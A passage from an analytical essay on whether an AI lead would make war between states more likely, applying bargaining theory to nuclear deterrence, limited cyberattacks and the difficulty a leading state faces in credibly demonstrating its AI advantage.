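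Doubt also doesn't always lead to caution. In 2003 American officials knew their evidence on Iraq was incomplete, but treated the uncertainty as a reason to act because they feared the worst case. They could do so partly because they expected the war to be cheap. Mueller likewise argues that some methods of attacking AI, such as hacking or sabotage, cost so little that a government might try them even with a small chance of success.

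### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon returned to the subject in Kreps and colleagues' collection and gave a reason to worry less. In his view, AGI would not undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea is far poorer than the United States and has fewer than a tenth as many people, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and would still do so if the United States had a huge advantage in AI.

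To escape this danger, the leader would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or to block every one the rival used. Fearon thinks neither is likely. The leader would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, and thousands of machines would have to work on the first try because nobody could rehearse the whole attack. The rival could add decoys, choose routes at random or smuggle bombs in by ship.

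In the bargaining model, the possibility of nuclear war greatly increases what each side expects to lose by fighting. Suppose that in a nuclear war each side would lose 20 times the value of whatever is in dispute. A 5 percent chance that the fight turns nuclear then adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to each side's expected loss. Two estimates of the leader's chance of winning can't differ by more than 1, so no disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal.

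Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match, because the side willing to run the greater risk gets its way, whether or not it is stronger. An AI lead would therefore give a state less leverage than it might expect, particularly if its rival cared more about the outcome. A leading state that overlooked this would overestimate its advantage even if every measure of its AI were perfect.

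His argument is convincing about conquest but weaker for smaller attacks, because their expected cost depends on the chance of escalation. If a cyberattack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to nuclear war, that risk adds only 0.02 to each side's expected cost. If there were no other costs, a disagreement of more than 0.04 could prevent a deal. Fearon himself expects AI to help states seize or hold marginal territory, and Mueller warns that limited attacks are the hardest to deter, partly because the victim may not know who carried them out.

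Fearon argues that a government could never be confident that a disarming strike would work, but its rival might still fear one. He thinks a planned nuclear attack is unlikely and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. States might also protect their weapons in dangerous ways, such as hiding them in foreign waters, long before AI was good enough to justify such precautions.

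### Why the leader can't simply prove its advantage

If disagreement about strength causes wars, the country ahead in AI could reduce the risk by showing its rival what its AI can do. This works well for weapons like aircraft carriers, since an enemy that sees one can't do much about it, but badly for an advantage that depends on surprise, because the rival can then prepare for it.

Suppose the leader's AI has found a way into the rival's electricity grid, raising the leader's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.8. If the leader proves this by describing the flaw, the rival will repair it, the leader's chance will fall back to 0.5, and the rival will concede at most 0.6. The leader could expect 0.7 from going to war without revealing the flaw, so it would rather attack than offer proof. Without proof, the rival has no reason to believe the leader's claim.

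This problem makes misjudgement harder to correct than in 1961, when the United States could announce what it knew about Soviet missiles without making its own less useful. Eisenhower's position was closer to the one AI might create, because publishing the photographs would have exposed the flights that took them.

The leader has some ways around the problem. It could break into a simulated network in front of the rival's experts, or let an independent institute publish success rates, as the UK AI Security Institute did for GPT-6 Astra. Such tests show a general ability without giving away any particular secret flaw, which would lose all its value once revealed. They might still prompt the rival to improve its defences, but the leader would keep most of its advantage if its model kept finding new flaws faster than the rival could repair them.

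The rival would also have to trust that the leader had not staged the test or hidden its best system. Inspectors could check, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are so similar and intermingled that inspections thorough enough to verify one would reveal industrial and military secrets in the other. An adversary could use those secrets to find weaknesses. The leader therefore has to choose between a vague demonstration that its rival may not believe and a detailed one that could help its rival catch up.
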